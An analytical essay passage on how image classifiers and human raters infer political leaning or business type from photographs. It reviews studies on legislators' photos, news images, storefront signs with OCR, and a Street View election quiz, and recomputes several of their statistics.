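The invented numbers can be used to estimate how many politicians this would take. The network has to learn that the Republican share is 50% when the logo is present, not 69%. If k politicians each post one photograph of volunteers in red, the Republican share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√k. The gap of 19 percentage points equals two standard deviations when k is about 28, which is a fifth of all the men in the collection. A person doesn't need these examples if they know that Habitat is a charity both parties support.

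The raters' correct guess is only weak evidence that they used this knowledge. The logo would have left them undecided, so something else must have led the majority to choose "Democrat", perhaps another detail in the picture, a belief that charity volunteers are liberal, or luck. The majority chose "Democrat" for 42% of all 272 photographs. If they would choose it 50% of the time when they understood the logo and 42% of the time when they didn't, the correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely with understanding as without it. That should raise an initial 50% probability that the raters had used the logo to 54%.

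People also tend to explain away less than they should. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared language models with 48 undergraduates on problems in which two independent causes could produce the same effect. When the students knew that the effect had occurred, their belief in one cause was only about 10 percentage points lower if the other cause was present than if it was absent. Most of the more than 20 models showed a much larger difference. The problems gave no information about how common or strong the causes were, so no exact answer was correct, and the students seem to have allowed for unmentioned causes, which is often sensible. Even so, a rater who recognized the Habitat logo could easily have kept treating red as a Republican color.

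The raters' success with slogans is better evidence of understanding, because a slogan, unlike the logo, is a strong reason to choose one party.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The published results fit all of these explanations. Xi and colleagues do not report how often the logo occurred, how large it was or why the raters answered as they did. The red shirts may not have caused the mistake, since the classifier could have reacted to the faces or the background.

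*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that is a good model for finding out why the classifier missed the logo and the slogans. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard collection had a source tag in small print in the corner. The researchers compared an older type of classifier with a fine-tuned neural network, both of which were accurate on horses. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier became much less sure of its answer, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Both models had trained on the same tagged pictures, so how often a mark appears does not by itself determine whether a model will rely on it.

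An equivalent test for the party classifier would start with the volunteers' photograph. Researchers could recolor the shirts gray and change nothing else. If the Republican score stayed the same, the color was not the problem. If it fell, they could restore the red and erase the logo. If the score then matched the original photograph's, that would suggest the network was not using the logo, but it would not explain why.

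Retraining the network could show why. Researchers could add the logo to red shirts in the training photographs, equally often in both parties, and vary its size and the number of accounts that show it. If the mistake disappeared when more accounts showed an 11-pixel logo, rarity was the main cause. If it disappeared only when the logo was larger, the network had been unable to detect the small one. If it persisted even with a large logo on dozens of accounts, that would point to a failure to explain away the shirt's color. Adding the logo to white shirts as well would show whether the network had learned to discount the color or only to treat the logo as a sign of a Democrat.

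For the slogans, researchers could put some phrases on signs in many training photographs and then test the network on new phrases made from the same words. A network that had learned each slogan as a picture would do well on the old phrases and fail on the new ones. Researchers could also run OCR on the photographs and give the text to two classifiers, one that had learned about words only from the party labels and one already trained on English text that covers American politics. The difference in their accuracy would measure how much of the problem was a lack of knowledge rather than a failure to read the signs.

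The raters need a separate test, in which one group could see the volunteers' photograph unaltered and another could see it with the logo blurred. If the logo cancels the effect of the color, as in the invented example, and people's guesses follow the probabilities, about 50% of the first group and 69% of the second should answer "Republican". With 50 people in each group, as many as rated each photograph in the original study, that difference would be about two standard errors. With 200 in each group, it would be nearly four.

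## Guessing the political leaning of news photographs

Adding OCR to a party classifier would help show why it missed the slogans. Thomas and Kovashka (2019) did something similar with news photographs in *Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data*. They trained a network to guess whether a photograph came from a left-leaning or right-leaning outlet, and compared it with a version that also received the words in the picture. They had about fifty times as many images as Xi and colleagues. They also asked people which cues they had used to judge the images, so the results show whether OCR helped when those cues were text or a logo.

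### A million photographs and eight kinds of cue

Thomas and Kovashka took the political leanings of news outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, then searched the left-leaning and right-leaning outlets for topics such as immigration, terrorism and LGBT rights, which gave them 1,861,336 images. Outlets often publish the same picture, and a network that had memorized it in training could recognize it in the test. They therefore removed duplicates and near-duplicates, leaving 1,079,588 unique images. If both sides had used a picture, they gave it the label of the side that used it more often.

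These are weak labels, and some are misleading, since a left-leaning outlet may publish a right-leaning image to criticize it. To find out how people interpret the images themselves, Thomas and Kovashka showed 3,237 of them to Mechanical Turk workers, at least three per image, who labeled each one as favoring the left, favoring the right or unclear. A majority chose left or right for only 993 images, or 31%.

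The workers also named the features they based their answers on. The most common was a known person, in 409 images, followed by text, in 267. Symbols such as a swastika or a pride flag were named for 104 images, and logos such as those of CNN and Fox for 77. The counts for all eight kinds of feature add up to 1,395, so some images had more than one.

### Training with the article and then without it

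The plain network in the comparison was a 50-layer ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the outlets' leanings. Thomas and Kovashka expected it to have trouble because the same objects appear on both sides. An article about immigration may have a photograph of a border wall, a protest or a politician giving a speech, whichever side publishes it. Their own method therefore uses the article that came with each photograph, but only during training:

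1. A program called Doc2Vec turns each article into a list of 200 numbers. It learns to do this by predicting each word from the words around it and from the article's own list, so articles about similar things get similar numbers.
2. The network computes features from the photograph. An extra layer combines them with the article's 200 numbers, and a classifier guesses the leaning from the combination. Training adjusts the network's filters along with these upper layers.
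3. The researchers remove the article and the upper layers, and freeze the filters.
4. They train a new final layer to guess the leaning from the image features alone. In the test, the network receives only the photograph.

Thomas and Kovashka suggest that this might work because the article accounts for the subject matter, so the filters can learn visual cues that the text lacks. This is plausible because a photograph changes the final weights in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. Suppose the label is 1 and the network would score the photograph 0.5 without the article but 0.95 with it. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, so the photograph changes the weights only a tenth as much. Photographs whose articles leave the label unclear therefore influence the filters most.

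The researchers tested the methods on 75,148 images that they had kept out of training, using the outlets' leanings as the correct answers:

| Method | Accuracy | Images right (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 67.8% | 50,950 |
| Network with OCR | 68.6% | 51,550 |
| Full two-stage method | 71.2% | 53,510 |

OCR added about 600 correct answers, or one for every 125 images. The full method added about 2,560. Random selection of test images can't explain either gain, because even if two networks made their mistakes independently, the difference in their number of correct answers would typically vary by only about 180.

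The second stage was essential. When the researchers trained with articles and then set the weights for the text to zero, accuracy was 67.7%, no better than the plain network's. The whole article was also necessary. With only the first one, two, five or ten sentences, accuracy was between 66.8% and 67.2%.

A network could also do well on this test by recognizing an outlet's house style or logo. Heat maps of the full method's decisions highlighted public figures' faces and logos, including those of PBS and Fox News, while the plain network's highlighted things like a microphone or a city in the background. To check whether the network relied on recognizing outlets, Thomas and Kovashka removed all of an outlet's images from training and tested on that outlet. Accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.6% on CNN's images, but from 60.7% to 56.6% on Breitbart's and from 68.5% to 62.8% on Newsmax's.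 The researchers call the decreases slight, but the one for Newsmax is larger than the full method's advantage over the plain network, so the network had learned a good deal that was specific to some outlets.

### Images that people judged by a logo or by text

Thomas and Kovashka also tested the methods on the images for which most workers had agreed on left or right. This time the workers' majority answer counted as correct. The table gives the accuracy for each kind of cue that the workers named:

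| Cue | Images | Plain network | With OCR | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known person | 409 | 56.7% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
| Text in image | 267 | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.7% |
| Several people | 237 | 72.2% | 73.0% | 76.8% |
| Cartoon, chart or similar | 130 | 57.7% | 57.7% | 58.5% |
| Symbols | 104 | 55.8% | 57.7% | 60.6% |
| Close-up of a face | 90 | 56.7% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| No people | 81 | 55.6% | 58.0% | 59.3% |
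| Logos | 77 | 54.5% | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| Average of the eight rows | | 59.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% |

OCR seems to have helped a great deal with logos but hardly at all with text. It raised the number of images classified correctly from 42 to 51 out of 77 for logos, and from 168 to 170 out of 267 for text.

The samples are small. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points for the logo images and 3.0 for the text images, so the 0.8-point gain on text is indistinguishable from zero. The gain of nine logo images is harder to judge because both networks were tested on the same images. By McNemar's test, a net gain of nine is significant at the 5% level only if the networks disagreed on 21 images or fewer. If their errors were independent, they would have disagreed on about 37. Thomas and Kovashka do not report how many images the networks disagreed on. Logos also had the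 largest gain of the eight rows, and the largest of several noisy differences tends to overstate the real effect.

The 2021 journal version of the study gives another reason for doubt. Thomas and Kovashka added a network trained in two stages, without articles or OCR. They trained the plain network as usual, then froze its lower layers and retrained the final layer on all the images at once. This network got 49 of the 77 logo images right, two fewer than the network with OCR, and 174 of the 267 text images, four more. On the outlets' labels it scored 68.7%, against 68.6% with OCR. Retraining one layer therefore helped about as much as adding OCR did. OCR might still have improved the retrained network, but the researchers do not report that combination.

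The full method's lead in the bottom row also depends on the average giving 77 logo images as much weight as 409 images of known people. If each cue is weighted by its number of images, the plain network scores 60.4%, the full method 61.0%, the network with OCR 61.4% and the retrained network about 61.6%. The full method's advantage on the outlets' labels is much more reliable, and the comparison with the retrained network suggests that about 2.5 points of that 3.4-point advantage came from the articles.

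### Why reading the words may not reveal the politics

Thomas and Kovashka took care over the reading itself. They gave the OCR software a vocabulary of the 100,000 most common words in their articles, since the standard one lacked names such as "Manafort", and they corrected the spelling of what it found. They then represented each word by an embedding, a list of numbers learned from the way the articles use the word, and combined the words in a picture as follows:

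text feature = (1/n) × [p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ]

Here w is a word's embedding, p is the software's confidence that it has read the word correctly, and n is the number of words. Word order doesn't affect this weighted average, so if p is the same for every word, "Yes to unions, no to bosses" and "No to unions, yes to bosses" have the same text feature.

The embeddings also place words close together when they appear in similar articles, even if the words belong to opposite political sides. In the researchers' lists, the nearest word to "Trump" is "Obama", the nearest to "FOX" is "NBC", and "conservative" is the third nearest to "liberal". A classifier can still learn to separate neighboring words if it has many examples of each. For a word with few examples, it has to rely on the neighbors, which may belong to the opposite side.

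Even if a network could read every sign perfectly, its training labels would still describe the outlet's leaning rather than the slogan's. A left-leaning outlet covering a rally against Obamacare may well show a sign that reads "DEFUND OBAMACARE", and the network then learns to associate those words with the left. The articles suggest that this could be common, since left-leaning outlets disproportionately mention people such as the white nationalist Richard Spencer and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, while right-leaning outlets disproportionately mention Barack Obama and Nancy Pelosi. A network given only the text of the articles identified the outlet's leaning 82.5% of the time, but it agreed with people on just 64.8% of the images that they had judged by text. OCR had already reached 63.7%, so reading more words was unlikely to raise the figure much.

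Logos are different because many belong to news outlets. A worker who reads "FOX" in the corner of a picture probably knows who made it, and both the worker's guess and the outlet's label are likely to follow from that. These logos are also common in news images, unlike the Habitat for Humanity logo in the legislators' photographs, so rarity is not an obstacle.

Extracting the words from a picture also loses information about how they looked and where they were. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection*, Vasilakes, Scarton and Zhao (2025) tested four vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. The models had to decide whether a tweet was for, against or neutral towards a target such as Joe Biden. In one experiment they received only the tweet's picture. On pictures containing text, Qwen2-VL had a macro F1 score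 of 0.370, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the three answers equally. Its score fell to 0.187 when the words were blacked out, but only to 0.318 when everything except the words was. Given the same words as plain text from OCR software, it scored 0.218. All four models did better with the words left in place than with the plain text. Vasilakes and colleagues conclude that the layout matters, though OCR mistakes could account for some of the difference.

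### Agreeing with people and naming the outlet

The test on the workers' answers measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about the outlet. The journal version reports how workers answered before and after they read the article. Adding up the counts for both kinds of outlet gives these totals:

| Workers saw | Matched the outlet | Chose the other side | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 118 | 103 | 515 |
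| Photograph and article | 271 | 106 | 359 |

Thomas and Kovashka take this as evidence that the outlets' labels capture a meaningful kind of bias. Workers' answers after reading the article support this view, since 72% of the clear ones matched the outlet. With the photograph alone, only 53% of 221 clear answers matched, which is within the range expected from random guessing. For pictures from right-leaning outlets, workers chose left 54 times and right 36 times.

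A program that always identified the outlet's leaning correctly would therefore have agreed with only 53% of these clear answers. The figure may be higher for the images on which most workers agreed, but a network that had learned its actual task well could still score low on that test.

This may be what happened with known people, where the full method got 213 of 409 images right, 19 fewer than the plain network. Workers often assumed that an image leaned the same way as the politician in it, so they labeled a picture of Trump as right-leaning. But outlets also publish many pictures of their opponents, usually less flattering ones. When Thomas and Kovashka trained a program to alter faces to look more typical of each side, Clinton's face became angry in the far-right version and Trump's in the far-left version. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025),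 which covers 30 politicians in 20 outlets over a decade, also finds that Fox News and Newsmax favor Republicans in their images and that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* favor Democrats. A network that had learned this pattern would assign an angry picture of Clinton to a right-leaning outlet. A worker who went by her party would label it left-leaning, and the network's answer would be scored as wrong.

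The majority answer also depends on which workers rate the image. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, collected about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images from 5,575 American adults and found that Democrats and Republicans rate the same images differently. Which party rated an image more favorably varied by image, but the gap for each image was fairly reproducible. When she randomly split each party's raters in half and measured the gaps separately, the two sets of gaps had a correlation of 0.74. Her raters said how they felt about an image, whereas Thomas and Kovashka's workers judged which side it favored, so the results may not carry over completely. But with as few as three workers per image, replacing a Democrat with a Republican could sometimes have changed the answer counted as correct.

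### A church and an actress

Thomas and Kovashka show a few photographs that people classified correctly and the full method did not. One is of a non-Western church. Workers tended to associate religion with the right, and the network could have learned the same link from the many churches in its training images. The researchers think this church looked too different from those. If so, the mistake is a long-tail problem like those Feldman describes, and more training photographs of such churches would probably have fixed it.

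Another photograph shows the British actress Emma Thompson being cited while campaigning for Greenpeace. The researchers say only that their algorithm cannot analyze such a complex scene. A person who guesses the leaning correctly probably recognizes her or the organization, knows that Greenpeace campaigns on the environment, and associates that cause with the left. OCR could supply the name if it were legible in the picture. Training on more photographs of protests would help less here than training on more photographs of churches would in the other case, because the network lacks knowledge about Greenpeace.

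Because pictures of protests, Hollywood and art are common in left-leaning outlets, the network correctly classified some that people got wrong. Both people and the network misclassified another photograph because its political leaning depended on the accompanying article.

### Combining the photograph with the article

In the journal version, predicting from the article alone was 82.5% accurate. Adding the photograph lowered accuracy to 80.3%.

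Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Late Fusion with Triplet Margin Objective for Multimodal Ideology Prediction and Analysis*, found that the result depends on how a model combines text and images. They collected 12,471 articles with their cover images from 25 outlets and sorted them into five classes: left, lean left, center, lean right and right. A text-only language model classified 85.1% correctly, and an image network 49.3%. When the team cropped the pictures to a single face, the image network's accuracy fell to 25.3% and it gave the same answer every time.

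Joining the text and image features end to end lowered accuracy to 82.4%, a drop much like the one in Thomas and Kovashka's results, and their method also joined the features this way. Qiu and colleagues then tried cross-modal attention, in which the model uses the text to decide which parts of the image matter, and the image to decide which parts of the text matter. This raised accuracy to 86.9%, or 1.7 points above the text alone. (Another table in the paper gives 85.5% for the same model, but this is the model's F1 score in the first table and looks like a copying error.)

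Further pretraining on news images and articles raised accuracy to 89.0%. Part of that gain came from a language model with extra training on political news rather than from the images.

The photographs added more when the text was short. On posts from political forums on Reddit, the title alone scored 76.8%, the image alone 70.9%, and the best combination 81.7%. On politicians' tweets, with moderates left out, the text alone scored 78.8% and the best combination 79.9%. The image alone scored 62.5%, not far above the 59.3% that Xi and colleagues got from legislators' Facebook photographs.

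## Storefront photographs: a classifier that learned to read some words

Words in a photograph sometimes name the correct label. ImageNet includes a plain container that a viewer can identify only by reading "face powder" on it. Russakovsky and colleagues give this example in a comparison of people with GoogLeNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2014. In *Ontological Supervision for Fine Grained Classification of Street View Storefronts*, Movshovitz-Attias, Yu and colleagues (2015) trained a network of the same design on photographs of businesses, whose signs often show what they sell. The network learned to use some of the words without being given the text of the signs.

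### People and GoogLeNet on ImageNet

In the ImageNet comparison, GoogLeNet and two human annotators each chose five of the 1,000 categories for every photograph, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the five. The annotators could consult 13 example images of each category. The first practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet. The second practiced on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 test images wrong. In about half of these errors, the annotator had overlooked the correct category in the list.

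The results for the first annotator break down as follows:

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator right | 1,352 | 72 |
| Annotator wrong | 46 | 30 |

McNemar's test gives (72 − 46)² / (72 + 46) = 5.7, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance, so this person was better than GoogLeNet. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) later reported a network that beat this person's 5.1% error rate, but cautioned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

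Russakovsky and colleagues also sorted the errors by hand, and the annotator and GoogLeNet turned out to have trouble with different things:

| Kind of error | GoogLeNet (102 errors) | Annotator (76 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 24 | 12 |
| Small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 0 |
| Statue, sketch, toy or other abstract form | 6 | 0 |
| Similar breeds or species | 7 | 28 |
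| Correct category overlooked | not applicable | 18 |
| Too few example images | not applicable | 4 |

People can identify a tiny object from what surrounds it. For example, a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are probably a quill. GoogLeNet was better than people at telling apart more than 120 breeds of dog, and it had hundreds of training images for each breed.

The face powder mistake belongs to a group of miscellaneous errors that also includes extreme close-ups, rotated pictures and collages. Russakovsky and colleagues do not say how many of these errors involved text, but the other rows of the table and about five wrong labels account for 77 of GoogLeNet's 102 errors. That leaves at most about 25 errors, or less than 2% of the test images, so being unable to read lowered a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet very little.

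### How the storefronts got their labels

It costs much more on a shopping street. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues show a sushi restaurant, a store selling benches and a pizza place with their names blurred, and it is hard to guess which is which. They wanted to automate business listings, which go out of date quickly because about 10% of establishments close every year. They built their labelled dataset in four steps:

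1. Workers looked at panoramas from Google Street View, a collection of street-level photographs, and marked the areas that showed a business. The panoramas came from cities in Europe, Australia and the Americas.
2. OCR software read the text in each area. A program then searched a database for a business within about one city block whose name, phone number or other details matched enough of that text. This produced 3 million pairs of an image and a business.
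3. The researchers added broader labels to each business's category. An Italian restaurant, for example, also became a "restaurant" and "food & drink".
4. They dropped the labels that had very few images. Many businesses had no category at all, and in the end 1.3 million images and 208 labels remained.

These labels are weak because nobody chose them by looking at the photographs, but they describe the business in the picture much more reliably than a party label describes a snapshot. The researchers took a GoogLeNet pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on 1.2 million of the images and tested it on the other 100,000. The test images came from different areas, so no business was in both sets. The network received only pixels and category labels, without the OCR text. Its top answer was one of the image's labels 69% of the time, and at least one of its top five was correct 83% of the time.

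### Blurring the word "Dental"

The network correctly classified a photograph of a dental center that doesn't look like one, giving the label "dentist" a score of 0.945. (The network scores each label separately, so the scores don't add up to one.) When the researchers blurred the word "Dental", "dentist" dropped out of the top five labels, which now included "cosmetics" and "beauty salon". When they blurred the name of a liquor store, the network classified it as some kind of restaurant.

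The classifier could recognize other businesses without the word. With "Auto" blurred, a car dealer still scored 0.996 for "automotive" and 0.995 for "store", though the more exact label "vehicle dealer" dropped out of the top five. A McDonald's with its name blurred scored 0.862 for "fast food restaurant".

Blurring a sign also changes its colors and texture, so these examples don't prove that the network used the word itself. The researchers' last test is more convincing because it left out other clues, such as a shop window or green cross. They made an artificial image containing only the word "pharmacy", and the network gave the label "pharmacy" a score of 0.969.

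Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues compare the network to a person in a country whose language she doesn't know, who learns that certain words go with certain businesses. She could find a pharmacy by the shape of the word but would learn nothing from a handwritten note on its door, and the network likewise has not learned to read in general. It can probably handle some variation in wording, since a filter that detects "Dent" would respond to both "Dental" and "Dentist". The researchers did not try misspellings or look-alike words, so it is unclear whether the network needed every letter of "pharmacy" or only its rough outline. They also tested only five blurred photographs and one artificial image, too few to tell how often the network relied on words.

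### Why these labels could teach words

ImageNet pretraining had probably given the network some features that respond to print, and distinguishing one piece of text from another helped it predict the storefront labels. Dental offices occupy all sorts of buildings, and the word on the sign may be the only thing many of them have in common. This kind of training can teach a network to use any pattern of print that goes with a label, whether or not the words mean anything, as happened with the Chinese watermarks in ImageNet's carton photographs.

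The legislators' photographs gave a classifier far less to learn from. Xi and colleagues used 20,400 photographs. The storefront collection is about 64 times as large and includes 13,000 images of laundry services alone. Its storefronts also belonged to many unrelated businesses, while the legislators' photographs came from just 136 accounts.

Having many labels helps too. Laundry services make up about 1% of the storefront images, so if a word unrelated to laundry happens to be on one laundry's sign, the next business with that word has only about a 1% chance of also being a laundry. With two equally common parties, the corresponding chance is 50%. A few repetitions can therefore separate a meaningful word from a coincidence on storefronts, but not in a party classifier's training set.

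The words were probably easier to see as well. Workers had marked out each business, and the network took a 220-by-220-pixel square as input. A six-letter word spanning half of that square has about 18 pixels per letter, while the whole Habitat for Humanity logo in the earlier example had 11.

### Legible signs and common businesses

A photograph could enter the storefront collection only if OCR software had read enough of its text to find the business in the database. Shops with no sign, or with lettering too ornate for the software, were likely to be missing from both the training and test sets. The 69% accuracy therefore applies to storefronts with fairly legible text, and it would probably be lower on an ordinary street. The researchers claim that the network learned text patterns "in multiple languages" without transcriptions. It received none, but the collection favored languages that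 the OCR software could already read.

The researchers also made the task easier by dropping rare labels, keeping 208 of more than 2,000 categories. This was reasonable for a product that needed reliable listings, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about rare words or symbols. A network that learned "pharmacy" from thousands of examples might still have failed on a kind of shop that appeared ten times.

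### Was it as accurate as people?

Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues say their system "achieves human level accuracy". They base this on two studies in which people looked at storefronts and chose from 13 options, including "other". In the first study, two people labeled each of 73,272 images and gave the same answer for 69% of them. In the second, three or four people labeled each of 20,000 images, and the researchers reported average agreement of 78%.

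The classifier's 69% measures accuracy, while the first group's 69% measures how often people agreed with each other. People who agree 69% of the time may be considerably more than 69% accurate. If two people are each right 83% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right on 69% of the images (0.83²). The classifier also had to choose from 208 labels, which is harder than choosing from 13, but it could be right with an answer as broad as "shopping".

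The 78% is not comparable with the first study's 69% either. When two out of three people agreed, the researchers counted this as 66% agreement, although only one of the three possible pairs had given the same answer. Almost all the images in the second study had either full agreement (9,938), two people out of three (8,535) or none (1,300). Counting pairs, as the first study did, gives:

(9,938 + 8,535 / 3) / 19,915 = 64%

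So the second group agreed slightly less often than the first, not more.

A fair test would give people and the classifier the same images and options. The researchers trained GoogLeNet on a 13-category version of the task, but they report only what share of the businesses of each type it could find while keeping 90% of its answers correct. It found 88% of the gas stations, 51% of the pharmacies and 24% of the food and drink businesses. For six of the 13 categories, it found less than 10%. There are no equivalent figures for people.

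The comparison is partly unfair to the classifier. People saw the photographs at full resolution, while the classifier received copies shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. Some of the automatic labels were also wrong. On 300 images checked by hand, at least one of the classifier's top five answers was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% on the automatic labels.

### Giving the classifier the words

Later researchers stopped relying on category labels to teach words and passed the text on the signs to the classifier. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating Scene Text and Visual Appearance for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, ran OCR on each picture and turned every word into an embedding. Their network then gave each word a weight according to how well it fitted the picture:

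weight of word i ∝ exp(vᵀ U wᵢ)

Here v is the list of features that GoogLeNet computes from the image, wᵢ is the word's embedding, and U is a grid of numbers learned in training. In a picture of a bakery, "cakes" and "pastries" got nearly all the weight and "open" almost none. The network added up the weighted embeddings and used the sum and the image features to classify the picture.

Bai and colleagues tested this on 24,255 ImageNet pictures of 28 kinds of building and business. For each category, they ranked the pictures by classifier score and measured how close the correct ones came to the top, with 100% for a perfect ranking. The average across categories was 61.3% for GoogLeNet alone and 79.6% for GoogLeNet combined with the words. Adding the words raised the result for pawnshops from 30.6% to 87.0% and for dry cleaners from 49.0% to 93.3%, but for massage parlors by only 0.4 points.

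On pictures with text, the average rose from 52.8% to 79.0%. Adding the words would have made much less difference if GoogLeNet had already learned to use the words on signs. It had trained on about 16,000 of these pictures, slightly fewer than the party classifier had, so the result fits the idea that learning words from category labels takes far more images. Pictures without text also improved, from 65.8% to 71.7%, which Bai and colleagues suggest came from other changes to the training, so the added words may not explain all of the gain on pictures with text.

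A classifier that depends on OCR also inherits its mistakes. On one dry cleaner's storefront, the software missed "LAUNDROMAT" but read "CIGARETTES", and the network classified the business as a tobacco shop.

Embeddings allow a classifier to use words that were never in its training photographs. *ST-Sem* (Sharifi Noorian, Psyllidis and Bozzon, 2019) compared the words on a sign with the names of 22 types of business, using embeddings that put English and German words in the same space. The program could match "Apotheke" to "pharmacy" even though it had no photographs of German pharmacies in training. On 1,100 Street View images from the United States and Germany, GoogLeNet alone scored 39.5% on the same kind of ranking measure, and the full method 70.1%. Part of the difference came from a better image network, which scored 42.2% without the words.

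Related words have similar embeddings, which was a problem for OCR on news images but helps here, because such words on shop signs usually belong to the same type of shop. There are exceptions, such as a storefront in the German and American collection that had both "pharmacy" and "beauty" on it, for which the program chose "beauty salon".

Some names need more than a dictionary meaning. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Mining with Scene Text for Fine-Grained Recognition*, give the example of a bottle labeled "Leninade", which Wikipedia describes as a Soviet-themed lemonade soda. Their method looks up possible Wikipedia entries for each word and adds their content to the word's representation. On the 28 kinds of building and business, it scored 2.6 points higher than an earlier method with the same image network and OCR software. On a new collection of crowd scenes, which includes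 demonstrations about Brexit and racial equality, the gain was 6.6 points. Background knowledge probably helped more there because a protest sign seldom names its category the way a shop sign does. The labels in that collection give the subject of a demonstration but not which side the crowd is on.

Networks got better at reading when researchers used words as the training labels. *Reading Text in the Wild with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) describes a network that learned to recognize words from artificially generated pictures of them, which didn't have to be labeled by hand. *Attention-based Extraction of Structured Information from Street View Imagery* (2017) used about a million storefront images, each labeled with a transcription of the business's name. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues had roughly as many images, but their category labels didn't identify the letters on each sign,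 as a transcription does.

Current systems combine these approaches. *MAPS* (Ruan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Chinese video company Kuaishou uses to keep its map listings up to date. OCR software produces a first reading of the text in a street photograph. A small vision-language model corrects it, discards advertisements and traffic signs, and works out which words belong to which business. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues had warned that text can be matched to the wrong business, using a photograph of a gas station in which the only readable text belonged to a Burger King behind it. A second, larger model compares each business with the existing listings and can consult maps or the web when the evidence conflicts.

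The system matches a business to its listing, creates a new listing or discards the observation. In a test on 197 images, it chose correctly 84.8% of the time. It has processed more than 100,000 images, taking an average of 21 seconds each, compared with 90 for a person. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that it may still miss businesses with no visible sign, and suggest using delivery records to find them.

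## Street View photographs: when human prior knowledge misleads

Knowing the word "pharmacy" helps a person classify a storefront, because shops with that word on the sign nearly always sell medicine. Beliefs about how Republicans and Democrats live are less dependable. They seem to have misled the raters of the Facebook photographs about a Democrat's yacht and about Republicans pictured with non-white people, but the evidence for that explanation was mostly a few selected pictures. In *Trucks Don't Mean Trump*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured such errors using millions of guesses.

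### A quiz with 16 million answers

In March 2021, *The New York Times* published a quiz in which readers looked at scenes from Google Street View and guessed whether most voters in each neighborhood had chosen Donald Trump or Joe Biden in the 2020 election. Each neighborhood was an electoral precinct, the smallest area with published results. The newspaper chose 10,000 voters' addresses at random, in a sample that matched the country's vote and population density. Readers made 16,135,392 guesses, about 1,614 for each image.

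Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues set aside 2,000 of the images for their final test. Individual guesses were right 62.7% of the time on these images, and the majority answer was right 70.7% of the time. The researchers' model, trained on election results, reached 75.1% accuracy.

People chose Trump too often. He won 44.9% of the 2,000 neighborhoods but received 53.8% of the guesses and 56.7% of the majority answers. Together with the majority's accuracy, these shares give its approximate record for each candidate:

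| Neighborhood voted for | Images | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Biden | 1,102 | 691 (63%) |
| Trump | 898 | 723 (81%) |

Unlike the raters of the Facebook photographs, readers who took the quiz had no sensible reason to favor the Republican answer, because Biden had won more of the neighborhoods. But their lean towards Trump explains only some of their mistakes. When the researchers raised the share of "Trump" answers needed to assign him a neighborhood, until the crowd gave him the right number of neighborhoods, accuracy rose only to 72.1%.

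### Estimating the best possible guess

A wrong answer can still be a good guess. Suppose a picture happens to show the only house with a Trump flag in a precinct that voted for Biden. "Trump" is then the best answer anyone could give from the picture. To find the avoidable mistakes, the researchers needed to compare people with the Bayes optimal guess, which is the more likely candidate given everything visible in the image. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so the team estimated them:

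1. They fine-tuned a ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet, on a separate collection of 52,025 Street View locations with known election results. It takes four views from each address and outputs a probability that the neighborhood voted for Trump. By itself, it got 74.0% of the test images right.
2. They combined the network's estimate f with h, the share of people who answered "Trump", using quiz images outside the test set. The resulting formula was p(Trump) = logistic(α + 22.2f + 2.0h), where α is a constant.
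3. They took "Trump" as the best guess if p was above 0.5, and "Biden" otherwise.

The yardstick for judging people includes their own answers because readers may notice something that the network misses, and the best possible guess should take that into account. If the network had added nothing to the readers' judgment, its coefficient would have been zero and the yardstick would have depended only on the readers' answers. Both coefficients were clearly above zero, so both the network and the readers contributed information.

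### Bias, variance and noise

The researchers then split the human error into three parts, adapting a method for analyzing machine learning programs. Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* defines the parts for a single example. In the quiz, t is the true result, y is one person's guess, yₘ is the most common guess and y* is the best possible guess. L(a, b) is 0 if a and b are the same and 1 if they differ.

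- Noise is the average of L(t, y*), or how often even the best guess is wrong because neighborhoods that look alike vote differently.
- Bias is L(y*, yₘ), which is 1 if the majority's answer differs from the best guess and 0 if it doesn't.
- Variance is the average of L(yₘ, y), or the share of people who disagree with the majority.

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues use a simpler version based on accuracy over the whole test set. (Their breakdown gives the model 75.2%, a rounding difference from the 75.1% elsewhere in the paper.)

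noise = 100% − accuracy of the best guess = 100 − 75.2 = 24.8 points

bias = accuracy of the best guess − accuracy of the majority = 75.2 − 70.7 = 4.5 points

variance = accuracy of the majority − accuracy of individuals = 70.7 − 62.7 = 8.0 points

The three parts add up to 37.3%, the share of individual guesses that were wrong. Two-thirds of this error is noise, which more skill at the quiz would not remove.

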